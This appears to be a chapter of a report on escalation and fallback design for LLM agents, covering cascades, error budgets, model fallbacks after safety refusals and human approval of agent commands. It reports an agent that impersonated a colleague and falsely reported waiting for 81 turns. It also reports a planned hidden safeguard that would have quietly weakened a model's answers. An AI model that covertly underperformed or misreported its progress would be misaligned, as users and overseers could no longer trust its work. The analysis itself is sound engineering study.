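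A second step can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had a model judge 300 claims from a fixed set of evidence. In a separate review, two models proposed quotations for and against each claim, and a third, the auditor, decided what each quotation established. Any verdict the review reached replaced the judge's. This improved every judge by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also overturned 4 to 5% of correct verdicts. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the review's errors more independent of the judge's.

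A larger judge model got fewer claims right than a smaller one, and an elaborate review did about as well as a majority vote at a similar cost. The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims and the 27-billion-parameter version on only 156, mostly because the larger one more often declined to decide. The smaller judge scored 195 with the review and 196 with a majority vote over five answers.

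### Giving each step an error budget

Because the errors add up, a builder can set an acceptable total and divide it among the steps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, turn this into a test that a cascade must pass before it goes into service. The builder first uses two sets of questions with known answers to choose the thresholds and the budget for each step. The builder then runs the finished cascade on a fresh set for each step and counts m, the number of wrong answers that the step keeps out of all n questions in the set. The step passes if

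(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the step's budget.

The added 1 counts one more error than the sample contained, which guards against a lucky result. If any step fails, the cascade does not go into service, and a fallback chosen beforehand answers the questions instead.

Suppose the refund shop accepts a total error rate of 10% and splits this into 7% for the small model, 2.5% for the strong model and 0.5% for the person. If three fresh sets of 1,000 requests produced the same counts as before, the adjusted rates would be 6.1%, 2.4% and just under 0.5%. The ladder would pass, but one more error by the person would make it fail. Smaller error budgets need larger samples. A step with a budget of 0.5% cannot pass with fewer than 199 requests, even if it makes no errors.

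The method guarantees that, on average, the chance of the system accepting a wrong answer is no higher than the total budget. The average covers repeated test samples as well as future questions, so a particular cascade that passed by luck can still exceed its budget. The guarantee holds even if the steps' errors are correlated, but the test questions and future questions must come from the same mix. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and a change such as a new returns policy could break it.

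The guarantee also covers only accepted answers, so it misses some errors. If no model's confidence reaches its threshold, the cascade returns its most confident answer but doesn't count it as accepted. Answers that the fallback returns after a failed test don't count as accepted either. The refund ladder avoids the first problem because the person accepts every request that arrives, but a shop would still have to measure its fallback's errors.

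Sun and colleagues tested the method on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag), with three small open models and a total budget of 45%. In the table, costs are relative to a simple routing method on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cascade: wrong answers accepted | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model alone: accuracy | Middle model alone: cost |
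|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The cascade stayed within its error budget on all three benchmarks, but the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate on each. A ladder can therefore be safe enough to meet its error budget and still not be worth using. The method was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points more accurate than a version that tested only the total, but each benchmark had only 300 test questions, so the difference was two to six answers.

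Separate budgets show the builder which step to adjust, but a ladder can fail even when its total is acceptable. When Sun and colleagues lowered the total budget on GSM8K to 25%, the cascade failed because the last model's rate was 3.12%, above its budget of 3.07%, even though the three adjusted rates added up to only 18.2%.

The MMLU results also suggest that the assumption that certification and test questions have the same mix can easily fail. The adjusted rates from the certification sets added up to 40.6%, but the cascade accepted wrong answers on only 16.7% of the test questions. On the other two benchmarks, the figures differed by two points or less. The MMLU certification questions were probably harder than the test questions. This mismatch was harmless, but a ladder certified on easy questions and then used on harder ones could exceed its budget.

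### Ten decisions in a row

The refund ladder is right on 91.3% of single decisions. If a task needs ten such decisions, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the ladder finishes without an error 0.913¹⁰, or about 40%, of the time. Having a perfect person at the last step of the ladder would raise that to only 42%. To get nine out of ten tasks right, the ladder would need to make about ten errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 87. About 38% of the ten-decision tasks would reach a person at least once, so people would also be busier than one would expect from the single-decision figures.

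Errors are rarely independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 99% accuracy on each decision, and half are hard, with 83.6%. The average is still 91.3%, but 54% of tasks finish without an error, because the errors cluster in the hard tasks. Suppose instead that accuracy starts at 91.3% and falls by one point with each decision, perhaps because the agent has more text to keep track of. Only 24% of tasks then finish without an error.

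Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the independence formula in *Beyond pass@1* with ten open models, 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. They treated a long task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicted 33.0% for long ones, but the model completed only 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than predicted because an agent that has made one error tends to make more.

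That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic. For a given average accuracy, more runs have no errors when errors follow one another, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. A result below the prediction more likely means that long tasks have harder steps, or more than four times as many steps. The shortfall is also not typical, since eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same formula predicts. Mistral 24B completed 62.6% of long tasks, more than twice the predicted 30%.

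There is better evidence that accuracy falls during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. Some later steps failed because of earlier mistakes, so the drop overstates how much harder the later steps are in themselves. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the independence formula a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law, because long runs tend to go either well or very badly. A builder can use the formula for a first estimate but needs to measure success on complete tasks.

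### Recovery after repeated tool failures

The formula also assumes that an error is final, although agents can often repair a failed tool call. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) measured how well open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters made such repairs. The score is the percentage of runs that succeed, minus a penalty for the share of steps spent on repeated calls. The table shows the score at six successive recovery steps for three of the five methods compared in the paper.

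| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 14-billion-parameter model | 34.8 | 21.4 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| CRITIC (the model critiques and revises its own work) | 68.4 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 49.1 |
| FORTIFY (trained on failures, and looks up similar ones) | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.5 | 69.0 | 59.5 |

Recovery attempts after the third were nearly worthless for the plain model, so an agent built on it should probably move to another step by then. An agent with a good recovery method can reasonably continue for longer, so the right limit on attempts depends on how the agent recovers as well as on which tool failed.

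Vuddanti and Chittiprolu argue that good early recovery prevents later failures. Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the methods differ at every step and no experiment improved the early steps alone. Runs that need a sixth recovery are probably also harder than average, which would account for part of the decline.

The paper's proposed law, which predicts the loss from imperfect recovery, is less convincing than its scores. The paper measures that loss against the best method tested, so that method's own loss should be close to zero. Yet FORTIFY, which leads the comparison, has an average loss of 1.87, and the plain model has 7.17.

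### Wrong work that the next step inherits

A stronger model may fail because it starts from a weaker model's mistake. If a small model handling a refund records that a parcel arrived on Monday when it arrived on Friday, the stronger model may apply the refund rules correctly to the wrong date.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced such mistakes through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record, such as a web page or another agent's message, contradicted the mistake before the run ended, but agents seldom acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on.

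Agents tried to recover in 34 of these 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no attempt fully corrected the mistake. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

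These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't describe agents in general. Runs in which an agent corrected its mistake probably succeeded and so were left out of the sample. Wang and colleagues also used a language model, Claude, to read and label the runs. In the cases they could compare, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) found an extreme case of a later stage inheriting damage from an earlier one. All 25 escalation outputs that the software could read succeeded when the evidence was clean, but none of 43 recovered the task after lossy compression had degraded the evidence. The paper warns that a different model, a new search or a person might have done better.

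*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise argues that long runs fail more because agents don't notice their first error than because errors are frequent. A builder can address this by having the agent recheck, at each step, the few facts its decision depends on. For a refund, these might be the delivery date, the amount paid and whether the customer has already been refunded.

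### Actions that cannot be undone, and time

The error sum counts only final results, so it misses harm that a step does before passing the task on. A fuller sum is

average loss per task = the total, over all steps, of r × (c + eL + hH),

where c is the cost of running the step, L the loss from an error, h the chance that the step does lasting harm and H the cost of that harm. Suppose the small model has already paid out $40 by mistake on five of the requests that it passes on. Later steps may decide all five correctly, so the count still shows 87 errors, but the shop has lost another $200, nearly as much as it pays the person to review 47 requests.

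Wang and colleagues warn that restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause a second payment, just as retrying after a timeout can. A system that discards duplicate requests may miss the repeat, because the agent writes each request afresh and the second may not match the first. It is safer to have ordinary code create one identifying key for each refund and to use that key at every step on the ladder.

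Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have left the account with the wrong name.

Time is easier to count, but the average wait can be misleading. If the small refund model takes 5 seconds, the strong one 20 seconds and the person two hours, the average request takes about six minutes, yet 78% of customers wait 5 seconds and 4.7% wait more than two hours. The failed attempts add only 25 seconds to the longest waits here, but a coding agent that works for 40 minutes before asking for help delays the person's answer by 40 minutes.

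## Handing work to another model and planning for its absence

The error counts so far are based on the assumption that the next step is available and can continue where the last one stopped. When the next step is another model, it may be busy or offline, and it may receive only part of the record. Anthropic's documentation of its fallback for refused requests covers both problems, describing what the second model receives and what happens when that model can't answer.

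### How a refused request reaches a second model

Anthropic's newer Claude models run with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects possible misuse, the developer's program receives a refusal, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Developers can arrange in advance for another Claude model to try the same request. The table describes the version of this fallback that runs on Anthropic's servers, with the same six entries used for the earlier ladders.

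| Entry | Anthropic's server-side refusal fallback |
|---|---|
| Steps | The requested model; then up to three named substitutes in order, or a default substitute |
| Trigger | A refusal by a safety classifier, and nothing else |
| Limit on attempts | One per model on the list |
| What passes on | The original request and, in some cases, the text written before the refusal |
| If the next step is absent | The refusal stands, and the response names a model to retry directly |
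| Way back | Later turns may go straight to the substitute for about an hour |

The default substitute depends on the refusal category, and some categories have none. For example, if a prompt asks the model to reproduce its private reasoning, the refusal stands, and Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt. Developers can name the substitutes themselves for more control, but every model on the list must support the features the request uses. Otherwise the API, the interface programs use to call the models, rejects the request before any model tries it.

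The fallback does not trigger when the first model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time. The program gets an error instead. Developers who want protection against outages have to add it separately.

After a fallback, the server usually sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute model. This avoids further refusals, which are likely because the flagged message is still in the conversation. But it also means that one flagged message can leave an otherwise harmless conversation with a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the program still has to handle the server sending a turn to the first model at any time.

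When an agent delegates work to other agents, every agent's calls need the fallback setting. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that only the agent that receives a refusal switches to the substitute model. The others stay on the original model, so two models of different ability may work on the same task.

### What the substitute receives

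A classifier can flag a problem before the first model starts answering or partway through its answer. If the answer is already underway, what the next model receives depends on whether the program uses streaming, which delivers the answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

| When the refusal comes | What the substitute works from |
|---|---|
| Before any output | The original request |
| Partway through, with streaming | The original request and the text so far, which it continues |
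| Partway through, without streaming | The original request only |

Even with streaming, the substitute model gets only the text of the interrupted answer, without the first model's private reasoning or tool calls. On the next turn, the developer must remove that reasoning and any calls to their own tools from the record. A search that ran on Anthropic's servers can stay if it has a result.

The original request includes the earlier conversation, so the substitute usually receives the results of tool calls from previous turns, but usually not the reasoning that connected them. For example, the API removes Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning for every model except Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

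Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, finds that the shop and the courier recorded different delivery dates, and concludes in its private reasoning that the courier is right. If a substitute model then takes over, it has both dates but not the conclusion, so it has to compare them again and may choose the shop's date instead.

A builder can reduce this loss by having the agent record what it has established, where each fact came from and which actions it has taken. The instruction needs careful wording, because asking for the model's full reasoning may itself cause a refusal. Anthropic says developers can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of actions. The notes would also help a person who takes over later.

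Missing tool records can cause repeated actions. If the program issues a refund as soon as the tool call appears in the stream, and the classifier then flags the response, the substitute model will have no record of the payment and may order it again. A single identifying key for each refund, as described earlier, would prevent the second payment.

The substitute also has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. A model can normally reuse stored computation from earlier turns at 10% of the usual input price, according to Bricken and colleagues, but storing it for a new model costs 1.25 to 2 times the usual price. In a long conversation, switching models could therefore make the earlier text 12.5 to 20 times as expensive to process. Anthropic refunds the difference for most of its models, but a builder who switches between other companies' models may have to pay it.

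### How well one model continues another's work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides some evidence from pre-release tests. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that each model attempted five times, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over the rest of the work after a refusal in 20.9% of trials. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

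Fable 5's loss is larger than these averages would predict. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If that gap were the same on every task, giving Opus 4.8 a fifth of the trials would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points, but it fell by 3.7. If the whole drop came from the trials that switched, those trials scored about 18 points lower than they would have without a switch.

Lost reasoning and tool records may explain part of this. The classifiers also probably flagged tasks that resemble security work, and Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on those or may have refused some too. Chance could account for a couple of points. Separating these causes would require running Opus 4.8 from scratch on the flagged tasks and comparing the results with those of the trials it took over.

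A builder can test whether the substitute model in their own agent does better starting fresh or continuing from the first model's partial work. If it does better starting fresh, the ladder should discard the partial work, unless the first model has already changed something outside the conversation.

### Why the substitute is less capable on purpose

Most escalation ladders pass difficult work to a more capable model, but Fable 5's passes suspicious work to a weaker one, because the danger comes from Fable 5's ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The weaker model can't help as much, but it can still answer a student's question about vaccines, so a harmless user loses less than with an outright refusal.

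Classifiers have difficulty distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost every biology question. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The gas company reasons similarly when it sends hundreds of false alarms to a person to avoid missing one leak.

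This caution makes the model less useful to harmless users. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions overall, but a biologist might have had one in nearly every session.

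How much a user loses also depends on the task. Opus 4.8 came within a few points of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, but on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a test based on real software changes, it scored 13.4% against Fable 5's 29.3%. A user with a task like those in FrontierCode Diamond might prefer to reword the request and keep using Fable 5.

An agent can set off a fallback without any suspicious request from its user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check files, search results and stored memories. A web page about malware could therefore move an agent to a weaker model halfway through an ordinary task.

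Users may also pay for the refusal. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier stopped before any output. By September 2026, it charged for such refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, to deter large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose these categories because it measured few false positives in them. Users flagged by mistake pay for both the refusal and the substitute model's answer.

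### What Anthropic hid when it launched Fable 5

Anthropic told users about most of these fallbacks when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but it hid the effects of one safeguard. News accounts disagree about what that safeguard did, so Anthropic's own statements are the better source.

The launch post said that Opus 4.8 would handle flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers), and that users would be told each time. It didn't mention a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as help building training systems or designing AI chips.

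Under this fourth safeguard, Fable 5 would give less effective help itself rather than hand the work to a substitute. The plan appears in the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anyone could read about the policy in the system card, but users couldn't tell when it had weakened an answer.

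Tech Jack Solutions instead describes a silent switch to Opus 4.8, and WinBuzzer (2026) says the hidden safeguard concerned distillation. The original wording contradicts both accounts. The launch guide for developers could add to the confusion because it called some retries "invisible". In those retries, the stream switched models before any output and carried no marker at that point. The usage record still named the model that answered, and such streams now begin with a marker.

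AI researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic changed the policy by June 11. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its explanation for hiding the original safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, so the company could release it sooner and with fewer false positives.

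That explanation is plausible, since attackers can learn from every visible refusal which wording failed. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the change might also cause more false positives for harmless users while the company refined the classifiers.

For anyone building an escalation ladder, though, a hidden reduction in quality is worse than a refusal. A refusal can trigger the next step of the ladder, while a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary one, so the system may accept it as finished work. Side effects are also harder to notice. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which suggests that it is difficult to weaken a model in one area without affecting others.

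### When the substitute is busy

Suppose an agent's requests produce twenty refusals a minute, and the substitute model accepts fifteen requests a minute. Each minute, fifteen of the refused requests get an answer and five come back to the program as refusals. The builder may have tested the fallback many times at low volume without seeing this.

Retrying the five requests a minute later doesn't help if refusals keep arriving at the same rate. The substitute then receives 25 requests and leaves ten unanswered, and after ten minutes the backlog is 50. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) makes the general point that overload often causes retries, which tend to make the overload worse. Waiting helps with a short burst, but a lasting shortage needs a higher limit or fewer requests.

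A developer can also need more capacity than the refusals alone require. If each of the twenty conversations sends three more turns straight to the substitute within the hour, the substitute eventually has to handle 80 requests a minute. Anthropic advises developers to set the substitute's rate limit for the refusals they expect, but the limit also has to cover these later turns.

The preferred model can become completely unavailable. In the weeks after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it, according to notices on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A fallback triggered by refusals would not have covered this, because no classifier had refused anything. A builder could have added a second fallback for outages, but some reliability engineers would have advised against it.

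### The case against fallback

In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon Web Services engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback. He distinguishes fallback from failover, which repeats the work on another copy of the same service. By this definition, sending a request to the same model in another data center is failover, and sending it to a different model is fallback.

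His main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds, which it looked up in a database. The database couldn't handle that many requests, so engineers put a cache of recent answers on each web server. They also wrote a fallback that queried the database directly if the cache failed.

The fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up under the load. This took down the entire website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

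Gabrielson uses such cases to argue against fallbacks. Engineers can't easily test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it, since these may involve many machines failing together. The fallback can also fail, or add load to a system that is already in trouble. It may contain a bug that nobody discovers for months, when the engineers who wrote the fallback have forgotten how it works. He would usually spend the effort on making the main service more reliable. *Modes Considered Harmful*, his 2006 essay on the same subject, treats the number of modes a system can run in as a measure of its complexity.

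He also asks why, if the fallback is good enough for an emergency, the system doesn't use it all the time. Amazon had no good answer, because it had the cache only because the database couldn't carry the normal load. With language models, there is often a good reason, since the usual model may give better results even when a weaker one is adequate for part of the work.

The rest of his case applies only partly to Anthropic's fallback. Refusals depend mostly on the content of requests, so they don't normally increase just because servers are failing. They also happen every day, which gives developers a chance to find mistakes early. An outage fallback, by contrast, may go unused for months and then receive all the traffic at once.

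In the refund example, the strong model normally receives 220 of every 1,000 requests. If the small model goes down and the strong one takes over, it receives all 1,000, about 4.5 times its usual load. If the shop set the strong model's rate limit for normal traffic, most customers would get no answer, including some whose requests the strong model would normally have handled.

Gabrielson accepts fallback when a system can't do without it, provided engineers run it as often as possible. For example, a service can run the primary and fallback methods continuously and choose at random between their results. He would call this failover, because both methods are part of normal operation.

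The refund shop could do something similar if its strong model made all the decisions and the small one were its substitute. Sending 20 of every 1,000 requests to the small model would save $1.80 in calls but cause two extra errors, costing $80. Calling both models on those 20 requests and keeping the strong model's decisions would add only 20 cents and cause no extra errors. This would show whether the small model still works, but not whether the shop can act on its decisions.

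A Microsoft design pattern is more favorable to fallback. It recommends falling back to another automated method or a person when an AI system is too uncertain to act and there is another way to reach the user's goal. Reasons to prepare a fallback include safety-critical uses and contracts that guarantee a service's availability. Microsoft also warns that a fallback may come too late or fail to fix the original problem, which brings its position closer to Gabrielson's. Gabrielson's objections are strongest against an untested fallback that shares a weakness with the service it replaces.

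### Services that fail together

A substitute's value depends heavily on whether it fails at the same time as the first service. Suppose two services are each up 99% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), so at least one is up 99.99% of the time. If half of the first service's outages also stop the second, both are down 0.5% of the time, so at least one is up only 99.5% of the time.

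| Arrangement | At least one service is up | Hours without service in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 99% | 88 |
| Two services, half of the first one's outages shared | 99.5% | 44 |
| Two services, independent | 99.99% | 0.9 |

The second service still halves the downtime when outages are shared, but a builder who assumes outages are independent would expect less than an hour of downtime and get almost two days. Shared difficulty creates the same problem with hard tasks.

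Two models from one company may share servers, a login system and a billing account, so a fault in any of these could stop both. Models from different companies can still run in the same data center or depend on the same piece of the builder's code. Cloud companies try to limit such shared failures. AWS, for instance, places groups of data centers apart, gives each group separate power and network connections, and avoids updating several groups at once.

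When a service fails, the redirected traffic can overload its substitute and make it fail too, even if the substitute has separate servers. A builder should therefore list what the two services share and test whether the substitute can carry the full load. Records of past outages help, but a few months of them may include too few outages to show how often both services fail together.

### A weaker answer, a wait or a safe stop

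When the preferred model is unavailable, the agent can use a weaker model, wait or stop. The earlier threshold rule applies to the choice between the first two. Suppose the strong model is down for an hour, no staff are on duty, and the small refund model has a 70% chance of being right. The strong model would have a 79% chance of being right and would cost $0.10.

| Loss from an error | Accept the small model's decision now | Use the strong model later | Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than |
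|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.00 | $2.20 | $0.80 |
| $40 | $12.00 | $8.50 | $3.50 |
| $400 | $120.00 | $84.10 | $35.90 |

A customer requesting a small refund may prefer an immediate decision, while the shop has good reason to hold a large one. Waiting also needs a time limit, because the agent rarely knows how long an outage will last. When the limit is reached, the agent should have a rule for choosing between using the weaker model and stopping.

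Stopping is the better choice when a wrong action would be hard to reverse or when nobody has tested the weaker model on the task. But stopping can do harm if it leaves work half finished. Before it stops, a refund agent, for example, should check whether any payment it started has gone through, save its findings and record what remains to be done.

Anthropic's apps let users make part of this choice. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This works well when the user is at the keyboard. An agent running overnight could sit idle until morning, so its builder should choose the response in advance.

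Microsoft suggests that users may not notice an automated fallback if the substitute performs almost as well. If they would notice, designers should consider telling them or letting them choose, particularly when the stakes are high. But whether users notice is a poor test, because people often ask a model questions whose answers they can't judge. The users whose answers Fable 5 was designed to weaken might not have noticed either. A better test is whether someone who knew about the switch might act differently, perhaps by checking the answer or waiting for the usual model.

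A useful notice would state that a different model answered, why, and what the user can do about it. For example, a shop might tell a customer that its usual system is unavailable, that a simpler one assessed the refund, and that the customer can ask for a new decision tomorrow. The notice should appear with each affected answer, because a customer who returns later may have missed the first one.

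With Anthropic's server-side fallback, the response includes a marker when one model refuses and another takes over, but not when a later turn goes straight to the substitute. A program that looks only for the marker would label only the first of the weaker model's answers, so it should check the usage record on every turn.

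## Handing work to a person

The person in the refund example is the most reliable and most expensive step on the ladder, deciding 97% of requests correctly. Real reviewers don't always do so well. Their accuracy depends on the kind of decision and can fall as requests pile up.

### Approving an agent's commands

In Claude Code's auto mode, the safety classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and the agent usually finds a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent escalates to the user, who has to approve actions again. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, approving one of these requests turns auto mode back on, and users can't change either limit.

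The fallback helps only if the user can tell a mistaken block from a correct one, and a study Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some reason to doubt that users can. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

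The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Using both the classifier and the testers would have helped very little. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. The testers' average success rate was much higher, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

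In the fallback, however, the user may have to judge commands that the classifier has already blocked. The testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands it blocked. If users did the same after repeated blocks, the fallback would let through most of the dangerous commands the classifier had stopped. The study didn't measure this. Its dangerous requests came up during ordinary work, whereas a request after three blocks is unusual and follows several notifications, so a user may read it more carefully.

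The study has other limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database, although they knew they were being evaluated. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. That number matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, and because enough false alarms trigger the fallback.

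In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error. Participants who missed the silent defects were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap is consistent with people paying more attention to one substantial decision than to many small ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on security warnings that showing people a prompt doesn't ensure that they understand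 the request or consider its consequences.

A builder can make human review more useful by asking for it less often and on larger decisions. A refund agent, for example, might ask for one approval that covers the amount, the reason and the payment method instead of three separate ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study doesn't contradict this, because someone who reviews one important change may be far more careful than someone facing their fiftieth prompt of the day.

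### Taking over a customer's conversation

People did better in a field experiment at Alibaba, where they took over whole conversations from an agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers at Taobao, the company's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that answered standard questions. These workers stepped in when the agent ran into trouble and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were simple enough for the agent.

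The agent shortened those chats by about 15%, with no clear change in how many customers came back about the same problem within a week. But customers rated those chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings of the other chats rose by 0.09 points, probably because the supervising workers could give them more attention. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, and quality did not change significantly.

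A worker took over from the agent in 65% of its chats. The table compares each group with similar chats that a worker handled from the start without the agent.

| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
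| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of chat length directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% instead of 50% in the second row. The lengths given here use the exact conversion.)

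Handovers worked well when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities. Those chats took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the beginning. Handovers after a customer became frustrated went much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that these handovers came too late and that workers made less effort because they saw little chance of saving the conversation. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after them, compared with 10.0 after the first kind, and were less likely to take the initiative, though they showed about as much empathy.

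Earlier handovers might prevent some of this damage, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Alibaba randomized the workers, not the reason for a handover or its timing. Wang and colleagues matched chats on features such as the topic, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, but matching can't identify which customers in the control group would have become frustrated with the agent. Some customers who lost patience with the agent would probably have done so with a person too, so the fall of 0.93 points likely overstates the harm from a late handover. Workers also chose which chats to take over early, and they may have picked the ones they could still save.

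Pay may also have affected the workers' effort. Their pay included a quality bonus for chats outside the agent's range, while the paper describes their pay for the agent's chats as depending on volume. A business that pays its staff by volume gives them little reason to spend extra time on a difficult handover.

Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating suggests that roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. Customers in these chats came back no more often than others, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have. Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked how the agent communicated. A trigger based on frustration would miss most of them, and better handovers would not help them.

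Customers may also lose patience quickly, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system no more than three minutes. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the survey, and people may wait longer than they say they would.

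### How quickly a queue grows

Each escalation also takes up time that staff could spend on other cases. Suppose an agent's requests for approval join a single queue, where staff can handle 50 an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 ÷ (cases staff can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

A case takes an average of 6 minutes with 40 arrivals an hour and 30 minutes with 48. A 20% increase in cases makes the average time five times as long because the staff have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

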